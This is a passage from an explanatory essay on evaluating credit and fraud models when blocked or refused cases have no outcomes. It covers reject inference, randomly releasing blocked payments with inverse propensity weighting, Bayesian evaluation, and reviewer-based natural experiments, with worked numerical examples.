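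In Banasik and Crook's two-equation version, a borrower defaults if f(X₁) + ε₁ ≥ 0, and the lender accepts an applicant if g(X₂) + ε₂ ≥ 0. X₁ and X₂ are recorded features, and ε₁ and ε₂ stand for everything unrecorded. An unrecorded court judgment raises ε₁ and lowers ε₂, so the two are negatively correlated. The model estimates this correlation along with both equations and corrects the default equation for it.

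The correction allows outcomes to be missing not at random, but it assumes that ε₁ and ε₂ follow a joint normal distribution, which nobody can check for the refused applicants. In practice, it also needs a recorded feature that affects acceptance but does not belong in the default equation. Banasik and Crook show that the correction helps only if the lender's decisions depended on something outside the recorded features, such as a clerk's overrides, that also affects default and is missing from the new model. If the lender followed its old scorecard exactly, ε₂ is always zero and there is no correlation to estimate. This is true even if the new model lacks a feature that the old scorecard used, in which case the estimates are biased and the method can't correct them.

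In the British data, the estimated correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.01, and none was statistically significant. The correction raised the strict lender's AUC from 0.7842 to 0.7844. Combining it with reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.7502.

Another approach needs a "shadow variable", a recorded fact that helps predict default but has no influence of its own on acceptance. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a 2013 study of a German bank that he had co-written. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The earlier study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had the least effect on acceptance. But it barely helped predict default, with a test statistic of 0.33, while Bücker's standard for a usable variable is 10.

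In the 2013 model, being a good borrower multiplied the estimated odds of acceptance by 939. Bücker's reanalysis gives a 95% range for this figure of 1.6 to about 630,000, and he cautions that he hasn't established how reliable even that range is. None of the bank's 13 characteristics would have done better, nor would any of the six he tested in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014.

Bücker proves that this follows from how scorecards are built. A scorecard built to predict default uses every characteristic that helps, and every characteristic it uses affects acceptance. With such a scorecard, a shadow variable can exist only if the scorecard couldn't use it in the form that predicts default. For example, default might be most common among the youngest and oldest applicants, while the scorecard can only make risk rise or fall steadily with age. A shadow variable might also exist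 if the lender built its scorecard for a different outcome or population.

### Why tests on accepted applicants mislead

Most studies of reject inference have had no outcomes for refused applicants, so many tested their methods on accepted applicants held out of training. Crook and Banasik measured how misleading this is for the strict British lender. Its model had an AUC of 0.865 on accepted applicants and 0.782 on all applicants. It classified 89% of accepted applicants correctly, but 70% of all applicants. Labelling every applicant good would have been right 67% of the time. Crook and Banasik call the gap between the results for accepted applicants and for all applicants "accept analysis delusion".

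Scores measured on accepted applicants can be inflated more for some models than for others, which makes it hard for a lender to pick the best one. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained a set of models with different settings and ranked them twice, once on accepted applicants and once on a sample that represented all applicants. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so for that lender, choosing the model that did best on accepted applicants was about as useful as choosing at random.

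Studies with outcomes for people the lender would normally refuse therefore deserve the most weight, but few exist. In a later paper, Kozodoi and colleagues list 28 earlier studies of reject inference and mark only seven as having a representative test sample. Four of those seven used data on the same British applicants from 1997.

The British results are discouraging. These are the strict lender's results on all applicants:

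| Method | AUC | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Train on accepted applicants only | 0.782 | 70.2% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | not reported | 69.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.737 | 69.8% |
| Selection model | 0.784 | 69.8% |
| Train on accepted applicants, but set the threshold using the true share of bad applicants | 0.782 | 72.6% |
| Train on everyone, with true outcomes | 0.805 | 73.7% |

Knowing the outcome of every refused applicant would have raised the share of correct classifications by about 3.5 percentage points. Knowing only the share of all applicants who would go bad would have provided 2.4 of those points. The model trained on accepted applicants ranked people reasonably well, but its threshold was wrong because it had learned from an unusually safe group. Crook and Banasik conclude that a lender should concentrate on estimating the share of all applicants who would go bad.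 Hard cutoff augmentation is meant to estimate it, but its estimates were too inaccurate to help.

Under the lender's normal rule, which would have accepted about two-thirds of applicants, training on everyone helped even less, improving the AUC by only 0.002. These findings come from one lender and from logistic regression and similar simple models, so they left open whether better algorithms and richer data would change the answer.

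### Labelling only some of the refused

Self-learning repeats the labelling in rounds. A model trained on accepted applicants scores the refused ones, and the engineers label only those with very high or very low scores. They add these people to the training data, retrain the model and score the rest. The method assumes that accepted and refused applicants come from the same population, but they don't, because the scorecard is designed to separate them. The model can give very high or very low scores that are wrong to people unlike any in its training data, and each round then trains on the previous round's mistakes.

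Kozodoi and colleagues designed a version called bias-aware self-learning to limit this damage. It first trains an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how unusual a case is, on accepted applicants and uses it to score how similar each refused applicant is to them. It then discards the least similar, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and the most similar, because they would add little.

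They then take a random sample of those who remain and score it with a logistic regression, a simple model that is less prone to extreme predictions than the one that will make the lending decisions. They label the people with the lowest predicted risk "good" and those with the highest "bad". The method adds more bad labels than good ones because refused applicants are riskier as a group. If it labels the safest 1% of a sample of 10,000 as good and the riskiest 2% as bad, it adds 100 good cases and 200 bad ones. Later rounds use the same score limits as the first.

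After each round, the researchers train a more powerful model on the enlarged data and evaluate it with a method that includes refused applicants. They stop when the model no longer improves, when nobody is left beyond the score limits, or after a set number of rounds, and they keep the best version. Most refused applicants may never get a label. The researchers designed the method this way because, in their simulations, labelling everybody added so much noise that the scorecard got worse.

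The researchers tested the method on small loans in Spain by the online lender Monedo, where three of the five had worked. They had 2,409 features for each of 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applicants. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. The share that went bad was 39% for ordinary accepted loans and 66% for randomly approved ones. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so these rates imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the loans it refused would have gone bad.

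Kozodoi and colleagues trained a scorecard with each method and tested it on the randomly approved loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the safest-looking 20% to 40% of applicants:

| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all refused applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Selection model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
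| Selection model (two-step Heckman) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad would have been correct for at least about three-quarters of them, yet it produced the worst scorecard. The traditional methods made little difference, much as in Britain. Bias-aware self-learning did better, with about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 than ignoring refused applicants. The researchers report that this lead is statistically significant, but their 100 test results come from four splits of the training data and 25 resamplings of the same 1,967 loans, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 independent trials would be.

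Monedo's conditions also suited the method, because its approvals were fully automated and there were few hidden reasons for refusal. In simulations, self-learning recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by training only on accepted applicants, and it helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. A Heckman model did very badly when a scorecard made all the decisions, but it did better than self-learning once staff overrode more than about 20% of them.

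Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) proposes a similar method, which labels refused applicants only if they are not outliers and the model is confident about them. It judges methods by a "kickout" measure, based on whether the accepted applicants whom a retrained model would now refuse were mostly bad ones. This measure doesn't need outcomes for refused applicants, but without them it can't show whether the newly accepted applicants would repay. A later version, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports that the method beats established ones on kickout but is only competitive on AUC, and describes a trade-off between the two. Bücker cites a more worrying result by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender retrains repeatedly, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses.

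### Correcting the test instead of the training data

Kozodoi and colleagues got more from using refused applicants to test a scorecard than from using them to train one. Their method, which they call Bayesian evaluation, works as follows:

1. Assemble a test set of accepted and refused applicants from the same period, in the proportions that the lender normally sees.
2. Give each refused applicant a prior probability of default, taken from the score that led to the refusal or from rescoring the application with an existing scorecard.
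3. Draw a random label for each refused applicant using that probability, so that someone with a 40% risk gets the label "bad" in about 40% of draws.
4. Calculate the chosen performance measure on the whole test set, using real labels for accepted applicants and drawn labels for the others.
5. Repeat the draw and average the results until another round changes the average by less than a small set amount.

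Suppose a new scorecard would accept 300 people from the test set. The lender had already accepted 200 of them, and 20 of those defaulted. It had refused the other 100, whose old scores give them an average default risk of 40%. A test on accepted applicants alone gives a default rate of 10%. Bayesian evaluation adds about 40 defaults in each draw, so its estimate is 60 in 300, or 20%. If the refused applicants' true risk was 60%, the right answer is 26.7%, so the estimate is still too low but much closer. (Despite the method's name, no step updates the prior in the light of new evidence.)

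At Monedo, the researchers compared each method's estimates with the scorecard's real performance on the randomly approved loans. Estimates of the AUC were typically off by 0.123 when the scorecard was tested on accepted applicants, and by 0.011 with Bayesian evaluation. For the share of bad loans among those accepted, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points when testing on accepted applicants, 3.2 when those applicants were reweighted, and 1.3 with Bayesian evaluation.

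The gap was far wider in the simulations, where a test on accepted applicants predicted that about 1% of loans would go bad, but the true rate was about 21%. Bayesian evaluation roughly halved the typical error, to nine percentage points, which would still be a serious mistake for a lender.

To put a value on both improvements, the researchers assumed an average loan of $375 with 17.33% interest, and a lender that loses half of what a defaulter owes. These terms are partly based on American loan statistics, so the results are not Monedo's actual profits. If p is the share of loans that go bad, the expected profit per loan is

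375 × 1.1733 × (1 − 0.5p) − 375.

This is about $12.50 when p is 23.9%, the rate for the scorecard that ignored refused applicants, and about $16.40 when p is 22.1%, the rate for self-learning. The difference is $3.90. Kozodoi and colleagues report a gain of $2.97, which matches the formula if they compared self-learning with reweighting.

To estimate the gain from Bayesian evaluation, they imagined a lender that uses its test results to choose what share of applicants to accept, from 10% to 50%. On the terms above, the lender loses money once more than 29.5% of its loans go bad, so a test that overstates the scorecard's performance can lead it to accept too many people. The researchers put the gain at $29.27 per loan, or about 8% more profit. The 8% appears to be a share of the amount lent, not an increase in profit, since $29.27 is 7.8% of $375 and larger than either of the profits per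 loan calculated above. The $29.27 also doesn't fit their statement that the gain peaks at 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Both figures are well above the gain from better training data.

This agrees with the British finding that most of the available improvement came from setting the right threshold. A scorecard trained on accepted applicants may rank people well enough to be useful even if its owner badly misjudges how many will default.

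Bayesian evaluation depends on the old scores, but they don't have to be very good. In the simulations it beat testing on accepted applicants even when the researchers badly corrupted the prior. It also did better when hidden factors influenced approvals, although its estimates became less accurate. However, it can't reveal that the old scorecard wrongly refused a group. If the old scores give members of that group an 80% risk of default, the evaluation will label about 80% of them as bad in every draw, and a new scorecard that rightly accepts them will appear to accept too many bad risks.

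## What does letting some blocked cases through reveal?

In random release, the firm lets through a small random sample of the cases it would have blocked and waits to see how they turn out. These real outcomes replace the estimates from reject inference and Bayesian evaluation.

### Releasing 5% of blocked payments

The simplest version that Manapat describes gives every blocked payment the same 5% chance of going through. Of the 100,000 payments that score above the threshold in his example of a million, the system releases about 5,000, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold. Each released payment stands for 20 that scored above it, which gives:

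- precision = 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.80
- fraud above the threshold = 4,000 × 20 = 80,000
- recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 0.89

These are estimates, since a different random 5,000 would have contained slightly more or less fraud. The standard error of a share s measured on n cases is √(s(1 − s) / n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000), or 0.0057. The 95% range for precision is about two standard errors either way, or 0.79 to 0.81. The range for recall is narrower, 0.888 to 0.890, because the operator counts the missed frauds directly and only the 80,000 is uncertain.

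If only 20,000 of the 100,000 payments had been fraudulent, the operator would have seen about 1,000 frauds among the released payments instead of 4,000. Even 100 released payments would be enough to distinguish the two cases, because about 80 would be fraudulent in one and about 20 in the other.

The recall of 0.89 is for the rule "block above 50" applied to every case. The running system deliberately let through 4,000 frauds that rule would have blocked, so it stops 76,000 of the 90,000, or 84%.

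Engineers can also use the released payments to correct the training data, but only if they weight them. In the earlier example of the anonymising service, the first model let through 2,000 payments, of which 100 were fraudulent, and blocked 48,000, of which 39,900 were fraudulent. Releasing 5% of the blocked payments adds about 2,400 to the training data, including about 1,995 frauds. If each of these 2,400 has a weight of 20, the fraud rate for anonymised payments is (1,995 × 20 + 100) / 50,000, or 80%, which is the true rate. Without the weights, it would be 48%. Manapat applies the same weights to the test data.

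### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

Releasing a flat 5% of blocked payments is wasteful. If the model is any good, a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, and releasing it costs money to confirm what the firm already believes. A payment that scores 51 could easily be honest. Manapat therefore lowers the propensity, the known probability that a given case goes through, as the score rises. The system releases many payments just above 50, fewer at 60, fewer still at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100.

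For each payment, the system looks up the propensity for that payment's score, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and allows the payment if the number is below the propensity. It logs the score, the propensity, what it would normally have done, and what it did.

Released payments no longer all represent the same number of payments, so each needs its own weight. Inverse propensity weighting sets that weight to one divided by the payment's propensity, which is its probability of being released. A fraud released with a probability of 0.01 counts as 100 frauds, representing itself and 99 similar ones that the system probably blocked.

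The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates of totals are right on average over all the ways the random draws could have gone. Let yᵢ be 1 if payment i is fraudulent and 0 if not, let pᵢ be its propensity, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the system lets it through and 0 if not. The estimated number of frauds is the sum of Aᵢyᵢ / pᵢ over all payments. Aᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ, so the average contribution of payment i is

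pᵢ × (yᵢ / pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = yᵢ.

Adding these up gives the true number of frauds. The argument doesn't assume that the model's scores are accurate or that fraud follows any particular pattern. It needs only a draw that ignores the outcome, which a random number generator guarantees. A logged random draw therefore makes outcomes missing at random by design. (Precision and recall are ratios of two such totals, so they are slightly biased in small samples, though the bias disappears as the data grow.)

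Manapat illustrates the calculation with four payments that went through:

| Score | Propensity | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraud |

The log also contains a payment that scored 55 and had a propensity of 0.3. The random draw did not select it to be let through, so the system blocked it. The calculation excludes this payment because it has no outcome.

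The total weight of fraud is 1 + 5, or 6. The rule in force blocks above 50, where the total weight is 9 and the weight of fraud is 5, so its precision is 5/9 and its recall is 5/6. The same four rows give results for two other thresholds:

| Block above | Weight blocked | Fraud blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

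### Testing rules that never went live

Nobody had to deploy the thresholds of 40 and 62 to get these figures. The weights depend only on the system that was running when the payments arrived, so engineers can apply any other rule to the log, or score the payments again with an entirely new model, and add up the weights of whatever it would have blocked. An ordinary A/B test sends part of the traffic to one model and part to another, and has to start again for each new candidate. One log of weighted payments can test as many candidates as the engineers like. (If they try hundreds and pick the winner, they should check it on fresh data, because the best of hundreds will have been partly lucky.)

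The log can also help choose the threshold. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com, suggests using data from a control group to find the threshold with the lowest cost. In Manapat's table, blocking above 50, the threshold in force, stops four honest payments and misses one fraud. Blocking above 40 also stops four honest payments but misses no fraud, and blocking above 62 stops no honest payments and misses one fraud. If a missed fraud costs $100 and a wrongly blocked payment $20, the thresholds of 40, 50 and 62 cost $80, $180 and $100, so 40 is the best. If a wrongly blocked payment costs $30, 62 is the best and 50 is still the worst.

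Four payments are too few for a real decision. Manapat suggests bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the logged rows, allowing repeats, and recalculating precision and recall. After about 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows how far the estimate could be off. With only four rows, 32% of the new samples would leave out the one released fraud, and the threshold of 50 would seem to catch no fraud. The spread is more informative with millions of rows.

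### When the weights mislead

The proof divides by pᵢ, so every case that matters to the estimate needs a propensity above zero. A fixed cutoff with no randomness, such as LendingClub's minimum credit score, violates this condition. Exempting a group from release also violates it, for instance when the law forbids the firm to serve them. The estimate then covers only the remaining cases.

Software may not produce a warning about this. An engineer who has no logged propensities can estimate them by fitting a smooth curve to past decisions. The curve never quite reaches zero, so the calculation still produces a number, but that number depends on the curve's shape. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, simulated blocking rules with a fixed cutoff and no randomness, and tried to estimate the share of blocked cases that were bad. Inverse propensity weighting was off by 10.7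 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for a model that predicted the missing outcomes. The 95% ranges from inverse propensity weighting contained the right answer about 24% of the time.

In a further test on real card payments, the ranges contained the right answer 95% of the time. Tocker had added random noise to the blocking score in that test, so similar payments could fall on either side of the cutoff. The result fits the theory, but most methods in the test gave wider ranges than necessary, which would also have made them more likely to contain the right answer.

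Very small propensities satisfy the condition but make estimates unstable. Suppose 2,000 payments score 100, all of them are fraudulent, and the system releases one in 1,000 at random. On average it releases two, which gives the correct estimate of 2,000. But it has a 14% chance of releasing none, which makes the estimate zero, and a 5% chance of releasing five or more, which makes the estimate at least 5,000. Stripe had this problem when it first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window. The figures jumped whenever a payment with an enormous weight, such as 10,000, entered or left the window. A flatter propensity curve would steady them but release more of the obvious fraud. Capping the weights would also steady them but make the total too low, because a fraud that should count as 10,000 might count as only 100.

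The logged propensities must also be accurate. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) calls accurate logging in randomised data the key to fair evaluation of this kind, and notes that most public recommendation datasets involve no randomisation. Accurate logging is hard in fraud systems because several components can act on one payment. Zamir's *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, written for the fraud-prevention company Sardine, lists these components as rules, model thresholds, AI agents, human reviewers and outside companies.

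Suppose the log records a propensity of 5% for each released payment, but a second rule then stops 1,000 of the 4,000 released frauds. The operator sees 3,000 frauds among the 4,000 payments that go through, and so estimates precision at 0.75 instead of 0.80 and blocked frauds at 60,000 instead of 80,000. To avoid these errors, the operator has to either exempt released payments from every check in the system or log the probability that a payment gets past all of them.

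Repeated attempts cause another error. A thief whose card fails may try again, ten times in a row in Manapat's example. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The attempts also aren't independent, since the second happens only because the system blocked the first. Manapat's solution is to make one random draw for the whole checkout session and then allow or block every attempt in it. A patient thief can still start new sessions to get another draw.

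Disputes also take as long to arrive for released payments as for any others, and Zamir recommends waiting at least 30 days and preferably 90. Measuring earlier distorts some measures more than others. If 10% of disputes are still outstanding in Manapat's example, the operator sees 3,600 frauds among the released payments and 9,000 below the threshold. Precision then appears to fall to 0.72, but recall stays at 0.89 (72,000 / 81,000) because the missing disputes reduce the numerator and denominator by the same proportion. Loan outcomes take far longer, so a lender that lets applicants through this year may have replaced the scorecard it is testing by the time the results are in.

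### Adding predictions to the weights

Doubly robust estimation reduces the jumpiness by combining the weights with a model's predictions. If m is the predicted probability that a payment is fraudulent, the payment contributes

m + A(y − m) / p.

Every payment contributes its prediction, and each payment that went through also contributes a weighted correction for how wrong the prediction was.

If the propensities are right, the correction averages y − m, so the expression averages y however bad the predictions are. The corrections average zero if the predictions are right on average for payments with the same recorded features, even if the propensities are wrong. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right, provided that nothing outside the recorded features influenced both the release and the outcome.

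If the model gives each of the 2,000 fraudulent payments with a one in 1,000 chance of release a 95% probability of fraud, its predictions add up to 1,900. Each released fraud adds 1,000 × 0.05, or 50, so the estimate is 1,900 if the system releases none, 2,000 if it releases two and 2,150 if it releases five. Plain weighting would give 0, 2,000 and 5,000. Large prediction errors can still shift the estimate a lot, though. If one of the 2,000 were honest and the system released it, that payment alone would lower the estimate by 950.

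Kozodoi and colleagues consider reweighting a poor fit for credit. The method comes from research on choosing between actions, such as which of several adverts to show, where the chosen action always produces a result that can be used to estimate the results of the others, but a refused loan produces no repayment result. Reweighting also works by adding up a loss for each loan, while AUC, a measure lenders often use, compares pairs of applicants and so can't be calculated for a single loan. They add that reweighting is biased if the firm has modelled its past decisions incorrectly.

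These objections apply mainly to lenders that have never approved anyone at random. A lender that releases refused applicants with known probabilities, or propensities, sees some of their repayments and doesn't have to model its past decisions. The problem with AUC is harder to fix. The lender can weight each pair of applicants by the inverse of the product of their propensities, but a pair with propensities of 1% each then gets a weight of 10,000. Fraud teams have less trouble because precision and recall at a given threshold are calculated from simple totals.

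Predictions can't make up for a complete lack of randomness. In Tocker's simulations with a fixed cutoff, a method meant to be doubly robust had an average error of 4.3 percentage points when the prediction model was of the wrong form, compared with 3.6 for the predictions alone. The propensities should have corrected for the faulty model, but with a fixed cutoff there were no real propensities to use.

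### Admitting fraud on purpose

The obvious objection is that the firm knowingly lets criminals succeed. In Manapat's example, 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments are thefts, which cost $400,000 at an assumed $100 each. The shop usually bears the cost of chargebacks, so a payment processor that releases fraud is experimenting at its customers' expense unless it compensates them. The cardholder also has to notice the charge and dispute it.

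A risk team can limit the loss by setting a budget. Manapat imagines a team that allows $10,000 a month for fraud it knowingly lets through. If released payments average $100 and 80% are fraudulent, each release costs $80 on average, so the budget covers 125 a month. The standard error of precision is then 0.036, so the 95% range is 0.80 plus or minus about seven percentage points. That range is much wider than the one from 5,000 releases, but it is still narrow enough to reveal a system that blocks mostly honest customers, at 2.5% of the cost.

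The firm can also limit the size of the payments it releases, for example to those under $50. It then loses less on each fraud but gets no evidence about larger payments, because their propensity, or chance of release, is zero. A better design gives large payments a small chance of release. Lenders can offer released applicants smaller loans, though whether somebody repays $200 is imperfect evidence of whether they would repay $2,000.

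The objection is more serious for loans because a borrower who defaults ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record, while a thief whose payment goes through suffers no harm. About two-thirds of the loans that Monedo approved at random went bad. On the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, the lender would have lost an average of about $80 per loan, or $158,000 on all 1,967. A lender can budget for that loss, but it doesn't include the harm to borrowers.

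The best argument for releasing some blocked cases is that wrongful refusals also do harm, which firms that never release anyone don't count. Mattei and Inhofe (2024), in *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends*, a report by the research firm Datos Insights, estimate that online merchants wrongly decline orders worth 1.51% of their sales, or about $174 billion worldwide in 2024. They put merchants' net fraud losses that year at about $29 billion, a sixth as much. This comparison overstates the loss from wrongful declines, because a merchant that declines a good order loses the profit on it but keeps the goods. The two losses are equal at a profit margin of about 16%, and fraud costs more at lower margins.

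The margin on a single order doesn't include the future sales lost when a customer never comes back. According to Signifyd's *How to Measure and Reduce Ecommerce False Declines*, 27% of loyal customers don't return to a retailer after a wrongful decline, and orders from loyal customers fall by 65%. Signifyd sells fraud prevention to retailers, so it has an interest in these numbers, and it can only count the wrongful declines it can detect.

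Merchants seem to underestimate how often they wrongly decline transactions. Mattei and Inhofe asked merchants for their rates and also calculated the rates from data the merchants supplied. Only 12% of merchants put their rate at 3% or higher, but 44% had a calculated rate above 3%. Even the calculated rates depend on merchants' own records, and few merchants have records from letting blocked transactions through.

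### What payment firms disclose

Mattei and Inhofe's survey is the best indication of how common this practice is. Datos Insights interviewed senior staff at 200 American and British online merchants between July and September 2023. Of the merchants that tracked wrongful declines, 16% in the United States and 24% in Britain used a control group, which the report describes as deliberately approving transactions that look fraudulent to see whether a chargeback follows. That is about 26 merchants, or 13% of the sample. More of the merchants that tracked wrongful declines relied on customers who tried again successfully or complained. The report's description doesn't require random selection, and if an analyst picks the transactions, nobody knows the probability that each one would be approved.

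Zamir describes a stricter control group, typically a random 1% of all traffic, that bypasses every rule, model and reviewer. For Manapat's million payments, that group would contain 10,000, of which about 9,000 would have gone through anyway, so the new information comes from the other 1,000. The design prevents a second rule from interfering, but it gives a payment that scores 100 the same chance of being selected as one that scores 51. Zamir considers it practical only for firms with enough traffic to get meaningful numbers and enough money to absorb the losses. Tocker adds that product or regulatory constraints often rule control groups out. The idea also appears in an American patent, *Software and methods for risk and fraud mitigation*, which claims a method of randomly exempting transactions from fraud rules to measure how the rules perform.

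Signifyd says it deliberately approves a few orders that a firm would normally decline, and that it covers any fraud losses itself when it does this for retailers, which answers the complaint about experimenting at the customer's expense. Signifyd then loosens its threshold if no chargebacks arrive, which is reasonable only after enough of these orders. Even if 10% of such orders are fraudulent, there is a 4% chance that a sample of 30 will contain no fraud.

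Stripe's most detailed public explanation is still Manapat's 2018 talk. *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, an abstract for a talk by Stripe employee Senthil Nathan, mentions that the company had used two approaches to counterfactual evaluation and found one more effective, but doesn't name either. *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a more recent ByteByteGo newsletter article based on Stripe's public posts, refers only to proprietary techniques for estimating what would have happened to blocked payments.

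Stripe does publish results that depend on such estimates. Stripe's *How we built it* says that the company's fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, but it doesn't explain how the company measured the 0.1%. If both figures describe the same payments, a million of them include 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked legitimate payments, so even a system that caught every fraud would have a precision of only about 50%. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* says that the system blocked $110 billion of fraud in 2025. That total depends on an estimate of how many blocked payments were fraudulent and on how the company counts a thief's repeated attempts to use the same card.

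Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template* similarly tells buyers of fraud software to demand that suppliers provide false positive rates from production rather than projections. Buyers should also ask whether the supplier let any blocked payments through, because production records alone aren't enough to calculate the rate.

At least one large company still treats the outcomes of blocked payments as unknowable. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a fraud model they trained at the online marketplace eBay on about 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones. They call the blocked payments' labels "fundamentally unobservable" and substitute risk scores from eBay's newer models. Letting through a random 1% of the blocked payments would have given them about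 39,000 real outcomes.

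## What can be learned if no blocked case is let through?

A firm that never releases blocked cases may still have useful evidence if people make some of its decisions. Reviewers sometimes disagree, so one may refuse a loan that another would have approved. If chance determines who reviews each case, the differences between reviewers create a natural experiment, an unplanned comparison that resembles a randomised trial.

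### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced a technique called contraction, which uses these differences to compare a model with human reviewers from recorded outcomes alone. The researchers tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Suppose a lender assigns applications to reviewers at random, and two of them decide 1,000 each. The lenient reviewer approves 900, of which 72 default. The strict reviewer approves 700, of which 49 default. The lender wants to know whether a new model would do better than the strict reviewer at the same approval rate.

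1. Take the 900 applications that the lenient reviewer approved, since their outcomes are known.
2. Use the model to rank them from riskiest to safest.
3. Remove the riskiest 200, which leaves 700 of the original 1,000 and so matches the strict reviewer's approval rate.
4. Count the remaining defaults. If 40 of the 200 removed applicants defaulted, 32 defaults remain.
5. Compare those 32 with the strict reviewer's 49.

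The model results in 17 fewer defaults per 1,000 applications. The 95% range for the difference is about 0 to 34, so the lender would need more cases to be confident. Contraction works even if reviewers know things that aren't in the file, because it doesn't require estimating how refused applicants would have behaved.

The method needs cases to be assigned to reviewers as if at random. If the lender sends existing customers to the lenient reviewer and strangers to the strict one, the 32 may reflect easier applicants rather than a better model. Fraud teams that give the hardest cases to senior analysts have the same problem. A firm can check whether the recorded details of its reviewers' cases are similar, but not whether the cases differ in ways nobody recorded.

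Contraction also requires the lenient reviewer to have decided many cases, and it can only make that reviewer's decisions stricter, so the lender in the example can't use it to test an approval rate of 95%. In the unpublished draft *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, Mathioudakis considers it a major drawback that the data must include reviewers at each approval rate of interest.

A subtler problem is that the model cannot choose any of the 100 applicants whom the lenient reviewer refused. Suppose it would have ranked 30 of them among the safest 700. Acting alone, it would have approved those 30 and only 670 of the others. If 29 of the 670 defaulted, the model's total defaults would be between 29 and 59, depending on how many of the 30 would have defaulted. It beats the strict reviewer only if that number is below 20. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved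 Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) makes the general point that contraction returns a single value from the range that the data allow.

### Estimating the risk of everyone who applied

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, regard contraction as a heuristic and give the idea a more rigorous basis. They treat the reviewer as an instrumental variable, something that shifts a decision but has no other connection to the outcome. This requires that reviewers differ in how they decide similar cases, and that, among cases with the same recorded features, assignment is unrelated to unrecorded features or the outcome. The reviewer must also affect the recorded outcome only by deciding whether it is observed. A lender would break this last condition if lenient reviewers also offered larger loans.

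Let D be 1 if the reviewer approves and 0 if not, Y be 1 for default, and Z identify the reviewer. For applicants with the same recorded features, the default rate if everyone got a loan is then

Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two reviewers, this is the difference in defaults divided by the difference in approvals. In the example it is (72 − 49) / (900 − 700), or 11.5%, which means 115 defaults if the lender approved all 1,000.

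For the formula to be correct, the reviewer's influence on approval must also be unrelated to the applicant's risk. In the example, the 200 extra people the lenient reviewer approves would have to be about as risky as applicants in general. But reviewers probably agree about the safest applicants and disagree about the doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

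Another approach is to extrapolate to an imaginary reviewer who approves everyone, as Arnold and colleagues did in work that Rambachan and colleagues discuss. A straight line through the two reviewers' results reaches 83.5 defaults at 1,000 approvals. This assumes that the last 100 applicants are no riskier than the 200 before them, which is optimistic because even the lenient reviewer refused them. With no assumption beyond random assignment, the total is between 72 defaults, if none of those 100 would default, and 172, if all of them would.

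More reviewers can narrow this range. Suppose a third reviewer approves 880 of another 1,000 applications, and 30 of those approved default. If all 120 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the total would be 150, so that is the upper limit. Because applications were assigned at random, the same limit applies to the other reviewers' applicants, apart from chance differences, and the range becomes 72 to 150. The upper limit comes from the skilled third reviewer and the lower one from the lenient reviewer, who approved more people who defaulted.

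Researchers have also used random assignment to evaluate human reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A firm that lets analysts override its model might likewise find that a few of them make better decisions than the model, even if overrides make decisions worse on average.

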